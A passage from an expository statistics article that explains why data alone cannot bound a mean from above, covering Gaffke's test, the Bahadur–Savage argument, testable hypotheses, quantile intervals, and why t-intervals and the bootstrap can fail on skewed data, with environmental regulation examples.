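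The same picture explains the missing upper bound. To bound the mean from above, one would add the largest possible loss to the sample instead of a zero, and that works if a cap is known. Without a cap, the added value is infinite. Its weight is never zero, so every weighted average is infinite as well. (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, get finite intervals for unbounded data by assuming a moment bound instead of a cap.)

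With a single loss of $200, one uniformly random cut divides the stick into two pieces. The 5% quantile of the weighted average is 5% of $200, or $10, the same as Markov's bound. If ten trials each cost $200, Gaffke's bound is $200 × 0.05^(1/10), or about $148, while Markov's inequality for the average still gives $10.

In the engineer's sample, 100 of the 10,001 pieces go to the $200 losses and 9,901 go to zeros. The total length of the 100 pieces has a beta distribution with parameters 100 and 9,901, and its 5% quantile is 0.00842. The lower bound is therefore

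$200 × 0.00842 = $1.68.

This equals the bound from counting, but the engineer did not have to guess the right level. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) provides Python and R packages that compute such quantiles in under a millisecond when the data take few distinct values.

The guarantee also holds for the system with the billion-dollar failure. In 99% of experiments that failure does not occur, and the lower bound is typically near $1.68, below the true mean of $1,002. In the remaining 1% it occurs, almost always once, and the bound jumps to about $5,100, which is too high. The bound is therefore wrong in 1% of experiments, within the permitted 5%.

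If a use can also earn money, up to a known maximum, the extra observation becomes that maximum gain instead of zero. With a maximum gain of $5, the engineer's lower bound stays at about $1.68. With a maximum gain of $10,000, it falls to about −$1, because a gain of that size once in 10,000 uses would be easy to miss and would lower the mean loss by $1.

### The proof of Gaffke's conjecture

Gaffke could not show that the test is valid for every sample size. According to *Sharp small-deviation inequalities for sums of independent nonnegative random variables* (Fu, Han and colleagues, 2026), he reduced the problem to distributions with only two possible values, proved validity for two observations and checked it numerically for up to 15.

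The general case stayed open for two decades, until Vlassis and Thomas proved it in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (July 2026). If independent non-negative losses each have a mean of at most θ, then K is at most α with probability at most α, for every number of trials and every α. The losses need not have the same distribution.

Fu and colleagues soon used the theorem to prove Uriel Feige's well-known conjecture, with an argument found by ChatGPT 5.6 Pro. They had a computer check the whole proof, including the Vlassis–Thomas theorem. For n trials with a common mean, Feige's inequality implies that the sample average exceeds the true mean by 1/n of that mean or more in at most 63% of experiments. There is no such limit on how often the sample average falls below the true mean. For the billion-dollar system, the average of 10,000 trials is too low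 99% of the time.

### Independence and a test that needs less of it

Independence is essential to these results. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a test that fails without it. The first of two trials costs $2 or nothing, with equal probability. If it costs $2, the second costs $1. If it costs nothing, the second costs $8 with probability one eighth and otherwise nothing. The first trial's mean cost is $1, and the second's is $1 whatever the first one cost. The hypothesis that the means are at most $1 is therefore true, yet Gaffke's test, run with a permitted error rate of 50%, rejects it with probability 9/16.

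The same paper contains a test, SymPol, that tolerates some dependence. It extends Markov's inequality from single losses to products. If the losses are independent with mean μ, the product of any k of them has mean μ^k, and so does the average of all such products. Markov's inequality then gives the lower bound

(α × average product of k losses)^(1/k).

For k = 1 this is the $0.10 from the sample average. For k = 2 it is $0.44, and the highest value, $1.56, comes at k = 23. Ming and colleagues proved that choosing the best k after seeing the data does not weaken the guarantee here, even though it resembles the forbidden choice of a lucky level. Their proof requires only that each loss has an expected value of at most μ given the results of all the other trials. Trials that share a common cause, such as the weather on the test day, can meet this condition if the expected loss is at most μ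 in every kind of weather.

Their result also settled a conjecture that Wang and Zhao made in 2003 about a likelihood-ratio test. The test compares the sample's highest probability under any distribution with a mean of at most θ to its highest probability under any distribution at all. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* contains an independent proof and adds another valid test, which extends the Clopper–Pearson method to arbitrary non-negative losses.

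| Method | 95% lower bound from the engineer's 10,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Markov's inequality for the sample average | $0.10 |
| Hoeffding's inequality, losses capped at $200 | none above zero |
| Likelihood ratio | $1.55 |
| SymPol | $1.56 |
| Gaffke | $1.68 |

The order of the last three rows holds for every sample. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) proved in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that Gaffke's bound is at least as high as SymPol's, which is at least as high as the one from the likelihood ratio. When the trials are independent, there is no reason to prefer either of the other two to Gaffke's.

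### How good Gaffke's bound is, and how to improve it

For large samples, a lower bound with a guarantee is nearly as tight as one without. The textbook formula, which has no guarantee, gives the engineer a one-sided lower bound of $1.67, a cent below Gaffke's. Ming and colleagues showed that for losses in a limited range, the difference between the two bounds shrinks faster than their distance from the sample average. The engineer need not know the upper end of the range, because the calculation of the lower bound doesn't use it. Gaffke's interval for bounded data also remains the best possible, to a first approximation, if the user demands ever higher confidence as the sample grows, whether the permitted error shrinks slowly or exponentially fast.

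In simulations with 30 trials and a true mean 20% above the tolerated one, Gaffke's test at the 5% level detected the excess 19% of the time for exponentially distributed losses, compared with 9% for SymPol. With 100 trials, the figures were 51% and 29%. For a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution and 30 trials, Gaffke's test detected the excess only 6% of the time. Gaffke's test outperforms SymPol mostly because it uses more of the permitted error rate. SymPol falsely rejected less than 1% of the time, although 5% was allowed. After the researchers adjusted both tests to the same actual error rate, the tests' power differed by less than one percentage point.

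Ming and colleagues also found that Gaffke's test is inadmissible for two or more observations, meaning that another valid test never gives a larger K and sometimes gives a smaller one. They found the best such test for two observations. It lowers K from 3.7% to 3.3% when the losses are $50 and $4,000 and the hypothesis is that the mean is at most $100. For three or more observations, they constructed a better test than Gaffke's, but the gain is slight in typical applications.

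Randomness helps more, at least with one observation. The engineer can divide Markov's bound by a random number between 0 and 1, as long as the result does not exceed the loss. After a $200 loss, a draw of 0.5 raises the lower bound from $10 to $20, and the 95% guarantee still holds. But two engineers with identical data would report different bounds.

Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026), in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, explain why large improvements are hard to find. Any rule for computing a lower bound ranks samples from least to most alarming. No valid rule that ranks samples as Gaffke's does gives a higher bound than Gaffke's for any sample. The improved tests do better by ranking some samples differently. Bissias and Learned-Miller also warn that if a system changes during testing, so that the trials have different means, the lower bound applies to the largest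 of those means and not to their average.

### Proving harm and proving safety

Suppose the employer tolerates an expected loss of up to $1 per use. The 10,000 trials show that the plain system's expected loss is higher, since the lower bound is $1.68. The hypothesis that the mean is at most $1 has a K below one in a billion, which is very strong evidence against it.

Now suppose the tolerance is $10. A lower bound of $1.68 is compatible with an acceptable system, but it doesn't show that the system is acceptable. As before, a valid 5% test can certify the system at most 5% of the time.

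A test can fail to show that a system's mean loss exceeds the tolerance even when it does. The billion-dollar system has a mean of $1,002, a hundred times the tolerance, but its records differ from those of the plain system in only 1% of experiments. The plain system's mean of $2 is within the tolerance, so a valid 5% test can flag it as over the tolerance at most 5% of the time. The test therefore flags the billion-dollar system in less than 6% of experiments.

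*Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* shows that, in general, detecting an excessive mean depends on how much the distribution differs from the closest distribution with a tolerable mean, not on how many dollars the mean lies above the tolerance. The paper measures this difference by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero for identical distributions. No valid test has useful power when this distance is much smaller than 1/n, and a good test almost always detects the excess when it is much larger. For the billion-dollar system, the distance is at most about one in a million, far below 1/10,000.

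More trials can raise the lower bound. Three million trials have a 95% chance of including at least one billion-dollar loss, and a single such loss would raise Gaffke's lower bound to about $19, enough to prove that the mean exceeds $10. If no such loss occurred, the trials would still not give a finite upper bound.

The same paper suggests using tests of this kind to certify that mean revenue exceeds the threshold for launching a product, or that mean expenditure stays within a budget. The revenue claim needs only a lower bound, which sales figures can provide, but the expenditure claim needs an upper bound, which also requires knowing something about the largest possible expense.

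## Which other quantities cannot be bounded from data, and which can

The Bahadur–Savage argument relies on the fact that distributions with very different means can produce almost the same data. Some other quantities, such as the variance, have the same problem, while the median and several others do not. To tell which quantities have it, we need a measure of how similar two distributions are.

### Total variation distance

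The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. The plain system never causes a $100 million loss, and the mixture from the proof causes one on average once every 100,000 uses, so the distance between them for a single use is 0.00001. For a record of 10,000 trials, the distance is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.095, which is the chance that the mixture produces at least one such loss.

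Rejecting a hypothesis is an event, so a test's rejection probabilities under two distributions can't differ by more than the total variation distance between their records. If a test certifies the mixture in at most 5% of experiments, it certifies the plain system in at most 14.5%. The mixture lemma gives a sharper limit of 5.53%. Both limits approach 5% as the added loss becomes rarer.

A hypothesis usually contains many distributions, and then their mixtures matter too. Suppose the engineer can run a machine only once and wants to know whether it always costs the same. The hypothesis is that the machine either always costs $0 or always costs $200. The alternative is that each run costs $0 or $200 with equal probability. The alternative is at a distance of one half from each consistent machine, but if a coin toss decides which consistent machine the engineer gets, the single trial has exactly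 the same distribution as under the alternative. A test that rejects each consistent machine at most 5% of the time therefore has a power of at most 5%. A second trial on the same machine would help, because two different results prove that the machine is inconsistent.

### When a useful test exists

In 1955 Charles Kraft published a criterion that he credited to Lucien Le Cam. A test exists whose smallest power exceeds its size by more than ε if and only if the total variation distance between the mixtures of the hypothesis and the mixtures of the alternative is more than ε.

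If the mixtures come arbitrarily close, no test has a smallest power above its size. This half of the criterion always holds. The other half, that a positive distance guarantees a useful test, requires a single measure, such as length on the number line, for which every event of measure zero has probability zero under all the distributions in question. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026), in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*, point out that many distribution-free classes violate this condition, including the class of all distributions with a given mean and a limit on the variance.

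They illustrate the failure with a single observation. Under the hypothesis, a system always causes the same loss, an unknown amount between $0 and $1. Under the alternative, the loss is uniformly distributed between $0 and $1. Any mixture of finitely many constant losses puts all its probability on finitely many amounts, and the uniform distribution gives those amounts probability zero. The distance between the mixture and the uniform distribution is therefore 1, so by the old criterion, a perfect test should exist. But a test of size 5% rejects with probability at most 5% whatever amount is observed, so it also rejects with probability at most 5% under the alternative.

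Larsson and colleagues repair the theorem by enlarging both sets of mixtures before measuring the distance between them. They add every limit that preserves the rejection probabilities of all tests. In the example, the uniform distribution is such a limit of mixtures of constant losses, so the distance drops from 1 to 0. With the enlarged sets, the criterion holds for any two hypotheses. Some of the added limits are not ordinary probability distributions. For example, a sequence of ever larger losses has a limit that gives probability zero to every bounded range, as if the loss were at infinity.

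The theory also gives the best test in a case close to the engineer's. Suppose no use can cost more than a known cap B, and a single trial must distinguish a mean of at most $2 from a mean of at least $1,002. The best test rejects the lower mean with probability equal to the loss divided by B. Its power exceeds its size by $1,000 ÷ B. This difference is 10 percentage points for a cap of $10,000, 0.001 points for a cap of $100 million, and zero without a cap.

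### Useless tests and occasionally infinite intervals

*Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, by Marinho Bertanha and Marcelo Moreira, distinguishes two kinds of impossibility. In type A, no test has power above its size. In type B, no valid confidence interval is always finite.

Type A impossibility arises when mixtures of distributions in the hypothesis come arbitrarily close to every distribution in the alternative. Type B impossibility requires only a single distribution that has, arbitrarily close to it, distributions with every possible value of the quantity. For the mean, every distribution has this property, so both types apply.

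A ratio of two means has only the type B problem. Suppose the engineer wants the loss per dollar of revenue and has independent, normally distributed estimates of average loss and average revenue, each with a standard error of $1. A tiny change in the true averages can give the ratio any value when both are near zero, but the ratio is easy to estimate when revenue is clearly positive.

Fieller's method, published in its standard form in 1954, handles both cases. It keeps every ratio r for which the loss estimate minus r times the revenue estimate is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. With estimates of $2 for the loss and $50 for the revenue, the 95% interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.079. If the revenue estimate is only $1, the method excludes just the ratios between about −1.45 and 0.04. The remaining set is unbounded, as it should be when the true revenue could easily be zero.

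Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1 − α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter in Errors-in-Variables and Related Models*, proved that in several standard models, including regression with an explanatory variable measured with error, no confidence interval for the key parameters has both positive confidence and finite expected length. When a method can produce infinite intervals, using only the finite ones can reduce the minimum coverage to zero. Tsao (1998) showed this for methods including Fieller's.

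Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics*, extended the type B result using a weaker notion of closeness, convergence in distribution. Tiny shifts in the values barely matter under this notion, so losses rounded to ever smaller units approach a continuous distribution, even though their total variation distance from it stays at 1. Near a distribution for which the data cannot determine a quantity with an unlimited range, a valid 95% set for that quantity must be infinite with a probability close to 95%. Dufour applied this to instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate causal effects. An instrument affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. If it might be almost unrelated to that cause, the usual interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, has a worst-case coverage of zero.

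### Sorting the quantities

The $100 million mixture gives a quick indication of which quantities are vulnerable.

| Quantity | Plain system | With a $100 million loss in 1 of 100,000 uses | Can data alone give a finite upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $2 | about $1,002 | No |
| Standard deviation | $19.90 | about $316,000 | No |
| Largest possible loss | $200 | $100 million | No |
| Average of the worst 5% of losses | $40 | about $20,040 | No |
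| Median | $0 | $0 | Yes |
| 99.9% quantile | $200 | $200 | Yes |
| Probability of a loss above $1,000 | 0 | 0.001% | Yes |
| Mean with losses capped at $1,000 | $2 | $2.01 | Yes |

The largest possible loss and the average of the worst 5% of losses are never smaller than the mean, so a valid upper bound for either would also be a valid upper bound for the mean, which the theorem rules out.

Data alone cannot bound the variance either, or its square root, the standard deviation. Suppose the engineer had an upper bound V for the variance that was valid with probability at least 97.5%. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of n trials lies within √(variance ÷ 0.025n) of the true mean with probability at least 97.5%. Replacing the variance with V gives a 95% interval for the mean that is finite whenever V is. Since a valid 95% interval for the mean must be infinite in at least 95% of experiments,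 V must be too.

The other quantities in the table can be bounded from data because a small change in the distribution can change them only by a limited amount. A probability changes by at most the total variation distance. A capped mean changes by at most the cap times that distance, which here is $1,000 × 0.00001, or one cent.

Quantiles need a little more care, because a small change in the distribution can make them jump. The 99% quantile is the smallest value with at least 99% of the probability at or below it. For the plain system it is $0, but if the chance of a $200 loss rises from 1% to 1.001%, it becomes $200. This doesn't prevent a bound, because after a change of total variation distance ε, the new 99% quantile still lies between the old quantiles at levels 99% − ε and 99% + ε. An interval that allows for slightly lower and higher levels will therefore cover the new quantile.

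In *Identification, weak instruments and statistical inference in econometrics*, Dufour (2003) argues from this contrast that, without strong assumptions about the distribution, quantiles are empirically meaningful but moments such as the mean and variance are not. This is too strong for non-negative losses, because 10,000 trials can show that the mean is at least $1.68.

### A distribution-free interval for a quantile

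The engineer can get an interval for the 99.9% quantile by sorting the 10,000 losses and counting down from the largest. At least 0.1% of the probability lies at or above the true quantile, so on average at least ten trials reach it. The chance that three or fewer reach it is about 1.0%. Otherwise, the fourth largest loss is at or above the quantile.

Similarly, at most 0.1% of the probability lies strictly above the quantile. The 18th largest loss is above the quantile only if 18 or more trials exceed it, and the chance of that is at most about 1.4%. The interval from the 18th largest to the fourth largest loss therefore contains the true 99.9% quantile with probability at least 97.5%, whatever the distribution.

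In the engineer's record both of these losses are $200, so the interval is the single value $200. If the 18th largest loss were $610 and the fourth largest $950, the interval would run from $610 to $950. The three losses above $950 could be a thousand times larger without changing the interval.

A quantile can be bounded from data only if its level is fixed and there are enough trials for that level. The largest of about 3,000 losses is a valid 95% upper bound for the 99.9% quantile, but the 99.999% quantile requires about 300,000 trials. As the level approaches 100%, the quantile approaches the largest possible loss, which no number of trials is enough to bound.

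### Semicontinuity

Data can bound some quantities on one side only. For example, data can bound the mean of a non-negative loss from below but not from above, because a tiny change in the distribution can abruptly raise the mean but not abruptly lower it. Mathematicians call such a quantity lower semicontinuous.

Donoho (1988) built a general method on this property in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*. One of his examples is the number of modes, or separate peaks, of a distribution's density curve. A tiny change to the distribution can add a small peak but cannot remove an existing one. A statistician can therefore be 95% confident that a distribution has at least three modes, but not that it has at most three.

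The method starts with a neighbourhood of the observed data, a set of distributions that contains the true one with 95% probability. The lower bound is the quantity's smallest value in this set. Suppose the engineer runs a million trials and 10,000 of them cost $200. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, there is at least a 95% chance that the observed share of losses at or below each level is within about 0.136 percentage points of the true probability, for all levels at once. The distribution with the smallest mean that fits these limits has a $200 loss in 0.864% of uses, which gives a lower bound of about $1.73. There is no largest mean, because the same limits allow 0.136% of uses to cause losses of any size.

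This neighbourhood is too crude for rare losses in a smaller sample. With 10,000 trials the margin is 1.36 percentage points, more than the 1% of trials that caused a loss, so the lower bound is $0. Gaffke's method gives a much better lower bound of $1.68 from the same data.

Whether a property is testable also depends on what the test must guarantee. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) showed that a suitable procedure for deciding from data whether a density has a single mode eventually stops making mistakes as the sample grows. This doesn't contradict Donoho, because no sample size is large enough to make the procedure reliable for every density.

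### Which hypotheses data can verify

Genin and Kelly (2017) generalize this asymmetry in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*. They call a hypothesis verifiable if, for every error rate α, there is a series of tests, one for each sample size, with two properties. If the hypothesis is false, each test accepts it with probability at most α. If it is true, the probability of accepting it approaches 100% as the sample grows.

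They proved that the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of distributions. A set is open if, for each distribution in it, all sufficiently close distributions are in the set too. Closeness here means convergence in distribution. The theorem assumes that the tests never depend on infinitely precise measurements, which holds when losses are recorded in whole cents. The engineer can even check the data after every trial, because open sets have tests that keep the total chance of ever wrongly accepting the hypothesis below α.

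For non-negative losses, the set of systems with an expected loss above $1 is open. It contains the plain system and every system close enough to it, because a small change cannot lower the mean of $2 by much. The set with an expected loss of at most $10 is not open, since systems with a mean of $1,002 lie arbitrarily close to the plain system, but the set with an expected loss above $10 is. Data can therefore refute the claim that a system's expected loss is at most $10, but can never verify it.

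Making a claim less precise sometimes makes it verifiable. No amount of data can verify that a coin lands heads with probability exactly 50%, because a coin with a very slightly different probability, such as 50.0001%, would produce nearly the same data. But as *Confirming the Null* (2024) points out, data can confirm that the probability lies within a range, say between 45% and 55%. This does not work for the mean of an unbounded loss. Data can no more verify that the mean is between $0 and $1 million than that it is exactly $2, because every distribution with a mean in that range is nearly indistinguishable from others with a mean above $1 million.

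The engineer also cannot verify the assumption that would solve the problem, which is that no loss can exceed $1,000. A single loss of $1,500 would refute it, but no record of losses can verify it, because some system with a very rare larger loss would produce the same record almost as often. Similarly, Ibeling and Icard (2021) show in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that data cannot verify any assumption that would generally let researchers work out, from experimental results, what would have happened to the same subjects under a different treatment.

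### Predicting a mean from covariates

The engineer often wants to know the expected loss under particular conditions, such as a given temperature. Statisticians call the temperature a covariate and the loss the response. The regression function gives the mean response for each value of the covariate.

In *Distribution-free inference for regression*, Lee and Barber (2021) study intervals that, for every distribution, contain the regression function's value at a new, randomly drawn covariate with probability at least 1 − α. If the response has no known limits, such an interval must contain every real number with probability at least 1 − α. Knowing a covariate such as temperature doesn't help, because a rare, enormous loss could occur at any temperature. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) notes that the interval's expected length must then be infinite. Distribution-free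 regression therefore needs at least a bounded response.

If the response is bounded and the covariate takes only a few distinct values, data can give a confidence interval for the mean response at each value. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* treats each value as a separate problem. Suppose losses cannot exceed $200 and the engineer runs 2,500 trials at each of four temperature settings. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval of plus or minus $5.43 around the average loss at each setting, and the width of these intervals shrinks towards zero as the number of trials grows.

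If the temperature varies continuously, no exact value occurs twice, and a bounded response is not enough to make the intervals shrink. The engineer cannot distinguish a smooth regression function with random scatter from a jagged one that passes through every observed point. In the jagged case, the mean loss at each temperature is the loss itself. A valid interval for the mean must therefore also contain the next individual loss with probability at least 1 − α.

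The same book derives a minimum width from this kind of argument. If the response lies between a and b and its variance at each temperature is at least σ², the expected width of a 1 − α interval is at least 2(1 − α)σ² ÷ (b − a). For the plain system, with the same 1% chance of a $200 loss at every temperature, even a billion trials cannot bring the expected width of a 95% interval below about $3.76, almost twice the mean.

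Quantiles lose much of their advantage when they are conditional on a covariate value. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* proves that an interval for the median response at a given covariate value must also be wide enough to cover individual responses. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) describes the same obstacle for other conditional quantiles.

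Lee and Barber also worked out what happens between these two extremes. Suppose the covariate takes M values with equal probability, and let n be the number of trials. The width of the best intervals can shrink towards zero if M is much smaller than n², but not if M is much larger. For 10,000 trials, n² is 100 million. With a million possible covariate values, the intervals can therefore still shrink as the trials increase, even though the engineer would observe only about 1% of those values.

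They are possible because some values occur twice by chance. In this example there would be about 50 such pairs. The engineer fits a regression function on separate data, subtracts its prediction from each of the two losses in a pair, and multiplies the two differences. The random scatter in the two losses is independent, so it averages out of the product. An error in the fitted function shifts both differences equally, so it contributes its square. The average product therefore estimates the squared error of the fitted function, without any assumption about the true function's shape. Lee and Barber's interval is still valid if the fitted function is poor, but it will be wide.

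## Why the t-interval and the bootstrap appear to work

The Bahadur–Savage theorem implies that the textbook interval for a mean has a worst-case coverage of zero. Yet statisticians use this interval every day, and the central limit theorem seems to justify it for every distribution with a finite variance. The two theorems are compatible because the central limit theorem keeps the distribution fixed and lets the sample grow, while Bahadur and Savage fixed the sampling plan and looked for the worst distribution.

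### One distribution at a time

The standard error of a sample average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. By the central limit theorem, the distance between the sample average and the true mean, measured in standard errors, approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A standard normal value lies within 1.96 of zero with probability 95%, so the coverage of the textbook interval approaches 95% as the sample grows. (The t-interval replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier from Student's distribution. With 10,000 trials the two are practically equal.)

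For the engineer's record, the interval is $2 plus or minus $0.39. If the system also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 million loss, the true mean is $1,002, and the interval misses it in the 90.5% of experiments where that loss never occurs. If the loss occurs once, the interval runs from about −$9,600 to $29,600, which contains $1,002. The coverage is therefore about 9.5%.

More trials raise the coverage for this system, but there are other systems with the same mean for which they hardly help:

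| Trials | $100 million loss, 1 in 100,000 uses | $10 billion loss, 1 in 10 million uses | $1 trillion loss, 1 in 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 92.6% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 94.5% | 63.2% | 1.0% |

Every column approaches 95% if we extend the table downwards, as the central limit theorem requires, but every row approaches zero if we extend it to the right.

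The columns illustrate a pointwise guarantee, and the rows show why it is not a uniform one. For any small margin ε, the two guarantees are:

- Pointwise: for every distribution, there is a sample size N such that the coverage is at least 95% − ε in all larger samples.
- Uniform: there is a sample size N such that, for every distribution, the coverage is at least 95% − ε in all larger samples.

The order of "for every" and "there is" matters. Every person has a birthday, but no single date is everyone's birthday. Similarly, N in the pointwise guarantee may depend on the distribution, which the engineer doesn't know. Azeem Shaikh's lecture notes *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* point out that even a sample of 10 billion may therefore be too small.

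*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) describes the gap between the two guarantees with an "effective sample size". This is roughly the sample size multiplied by the share of the variance that comes from values common enough to turn up in a sample of that size. For the plain system the share is 1, so all 10,000 trials count. For the mixture with the $100 million loss, the share is about 1 in 100,000, so the effective sample size is 0.1. For every fixed distribution, the share reaches 1 in the limit as the sample grows, so the result is consistent with the central limit theorem. For this mixture, the share gets there at about 300,000 trials.

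### A true hypothesis that the t-test almost always rejects

The t-test, the counterpart of the t-interval, tests whether a mean is zero against the alternative that it is positive. It divides the sample average by its estimated standard error and rejects zero if the ratio is above 1.645 (for a 5% test in a large sample). Shaikh's notes show that at any sample size this test can reject a true hypothesis with probability as close to 1 as we like.

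The example is a distribution with only two values. It gives the value p with probability 1 − p, and the value −(1 − p) with probability p. The mean is

(1 − p) × p − p × (1 − p) = 0,

so the hypothesis is true. But all n observations equal p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In that case the average is positive and the estimated standard error is zero, so the test rejects. To make this happen with probability c, we choose p = 1 − c^(1/n).

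For 10,000 observations and c = 99%, p is about one in a million. Multiplying both values by the same number gives a more familiar case, a machine that earns $1 in nearly every use and loses about $995,000 once in 995,000 uses. Its average profit is zero. In 99% of experiments, the engineer sees 10,000 profits of $1 each and concludes from the t-test that the machine makes money.

A careful engineer would be suspicious of 10,000 identical results. Canay (2021), in *Uniformity of the t-Test*, makes the results vary by adding random noise with mean zero to every value. For the machine, the noise can be as large as 98 cents in either direction. The profits then range from 2 cents to $1.98, but the true mean is still zero and the test still rejects at least 99% of the time.

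The original two values lie between −1 and 1 for every p, but the t-test does not use a known range, so it fails even when we have one. Canay traces the failure to skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential distribution, a common model for waiting times. For the machine, it is about −1,000, and its magnitude grows without limit as p shrinks.

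Novak (2020), in *On the T-test*, quotes a textbook by Lehmann that calls the size of the t-test "relatively insensitive to nonnormality (at least for large samples)". This is correct for each distribution separately. But Novak proved that for any large sample size and any cut-off, there is a bounded distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for which the normal approximation to the rejection probability is off by at least about a quarter of its value. If the expected number of rare values in the sample stays fixed as the sample grows, the distribution of the test statistic approaches one based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, rather than a normal distribution.

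### Why resampling cannot supply a missing loss

The bootstrap replaces the normal approximation with a computation. The engineer draws 10,000 results at random from the record, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates their average. The engineer repeats this a few thousand times, and the range covered by the middle 95% of these averages is the percentile interval, the simplest bootstrap interval.

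Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, calls the idea behind the bootstrap a plug-in principle. We don't know how the sample average varies around the true mean, so we calculate how it would vary if the sample were the true distribution. This works well if the sample resembles the true distribution in everything that affects the mean.

The engineer's record contains only zeros and 200s, so every resample does too, and no resampled average can exceed $200, although the mixture has a mean of $1,002. The percentile interval is about $1.60 to $2.40, close to the textbook one. If the $100 million loss occurs once in the trials, the bootstrap instead treats it as happening once in 10,000 uses, which is ten times too often.

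The bootstrap-t method resamples the ratio used in the t-test instead of the average. Its intervals can extend beyond the largest observation, and Owen found that they can even be infinite in small samples of counts. They become infinite because some resamples consist of identical values, so an infinite interval is not evidence of a danger outside the sample. When the rare loss is missing from the record, neither the bootstrap-t nor any other analysis of the record can distinguish the mixture from the plain system.

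### How large a sample skewed data need

A common rule of thumb is that 30 observations are enough for the t-interval. Owen collects much larger figures. Tim Hesterberg found that exponential data require at least 4,815 observations if the chance of error on each side of a 95% interval must be within a quarter of a percentage point of the intended 2.5%. Boos and Hughes-Oliver set a looser target, a total coverage of at least 94%, and suggested a sample size of

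(5.66 × skewness)².

This gives about 130 observations for exponential data. For some very skewed data from online shops, Kohavi and colleagues found that it gives 114,000.

The plain system has a skewness of about 9.8, so the formula gives about 3,100 trials. The engineer's 10,000 are more than enough. With the $100 million loss, the skewness is about 316 and the formula gives 3.2 million trials. When a single rare loss dominates, the formula requires enough trials to see that loss about 32 times.

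However, the formula requires the skewness of the true distribution. If the engineer estimates the skewness from a record without the rare loss, the answer is again about 9.8, and the formula wrongly indicates that 10,000 trials are enough.

### Coverage in simulations and in practice

A simulation can measure coverage because the researcher chooses the distribution and so knows its mean. The t-interval does very well when the errors are roughly symmetric. In a study Owen describes, L'Ecuyer and colleagues compared methods on 2,400 numerical integration tasks, where the estimates are nearly symmetric but can have heavy tails. They counted a method as failing a task if fewer than 927 of 1,000 nominal 95% intervals contained the true value. The t-interval failed 3 tasks, the bootstrap-t 81 and the percentile bootstrap 1,698.

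With skewed data, better coverage usually requires longer intervals. Owen simulated 10,000 samples of ten exponential observations with a true mean of 1. The ordinary bootstrap-t covered the mean 94.2% of the time, with intervals averaging 1.87 in length. A variant that gives each observation a weight of either zero or two covered it 98.8% of the time, with intervals averaging 4.70.

Medical costs are typically very skewed because a few patients need long and expensive care. In simulated trials that randomise whole clinics instead of single patients, intervals based on standard errors have still covered the true cost difference about 94% of the time. But *Assessing and Comparing Costs* (O'Hagan and Stevens, 2003) argues that both the bootstrap and normal-theory methods can mislead with cost data even when they are technically valid. Suppose a treatment costs about $1,000 for most patients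 and $100,000 for the 1% who develop a complication, so the mean is about $1,990. A trial of 100 patients has a 37% chance of including no complications, in which case both methods give a narrow interval around $1,000.

Environmental regulators in the United States commonly compare a 95% upper confidence limit for a pollutant's mean concentration with the clean-up standard. If the limit is below the true mean, they may declare a contaminated site clean.

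Singh, Singh and Iaci (2002) tested 95% confidence limits for the mean in *Estimation of the Exposure Point Concentration Term Using a Gamma Distribution*, written for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They simulated data from gamma distributions, which range from nearly symmetric to extremely skewed. For each combination of distribution shape and sample size, from 5 to 100, they drew 15,000 samples. The limits from Student's t and the simplest bootstrap covered the mean less than 95% of the time. The bootstrap-t limits covered it about 90% of the time, and came closer to 95% in larger samples.

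One example used 20 values from a very skewed lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a normal distribution. The true mean was about 13,360, but the sample average was only 1,284.

| Method | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| Student's t | 2,518 |
| Gamma model | 3,278 |
| Chebyshev (average plus 4.36 standard errors) | 4,395 |
| Bootstrap-t | 5,823 |
| Lognormal model | 87,052 |

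Only the limit from the correct model was above the true mean, and it was more than six times that mean. Singh and colleagues still recommended the gamma limit of 3,278, because they considered the lognormal model's mean unrealistically high for environmental data. That judgement didn't come from the sample, though it may be sensible for soil. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the gamma model, even though the true mean was ten times the model's estimate of 1,278.

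The EPA had to choose between coverage and length in later versions of its software, ProUCL. According to the EPA's *ProUCL Software* page, version 5.2 (2022) no longer recommends the Chebyshev limit because it can greatly overestimate the mean, which leads regulators to treat clean sites as contaminated. For some very skewed or small samples, the program now recommends no limit and advises the user to contact a statistician.

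In *Review of ProUCL Version 5.2*, written for Florida's environmental regulator, Stuchal (2023) objected to the change. The developers' own simulations showed that, for ten samples of moderately skewed lognormal data, the recommended "95%" limit fell below the mean 20% of the time instead of 5%. Ten samples is the minimum under Florida's rules, and the program did not warn the user of the problem. Stuchal advised Florida to keep using version 5.1.

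### Are only contrived distributions a problem?

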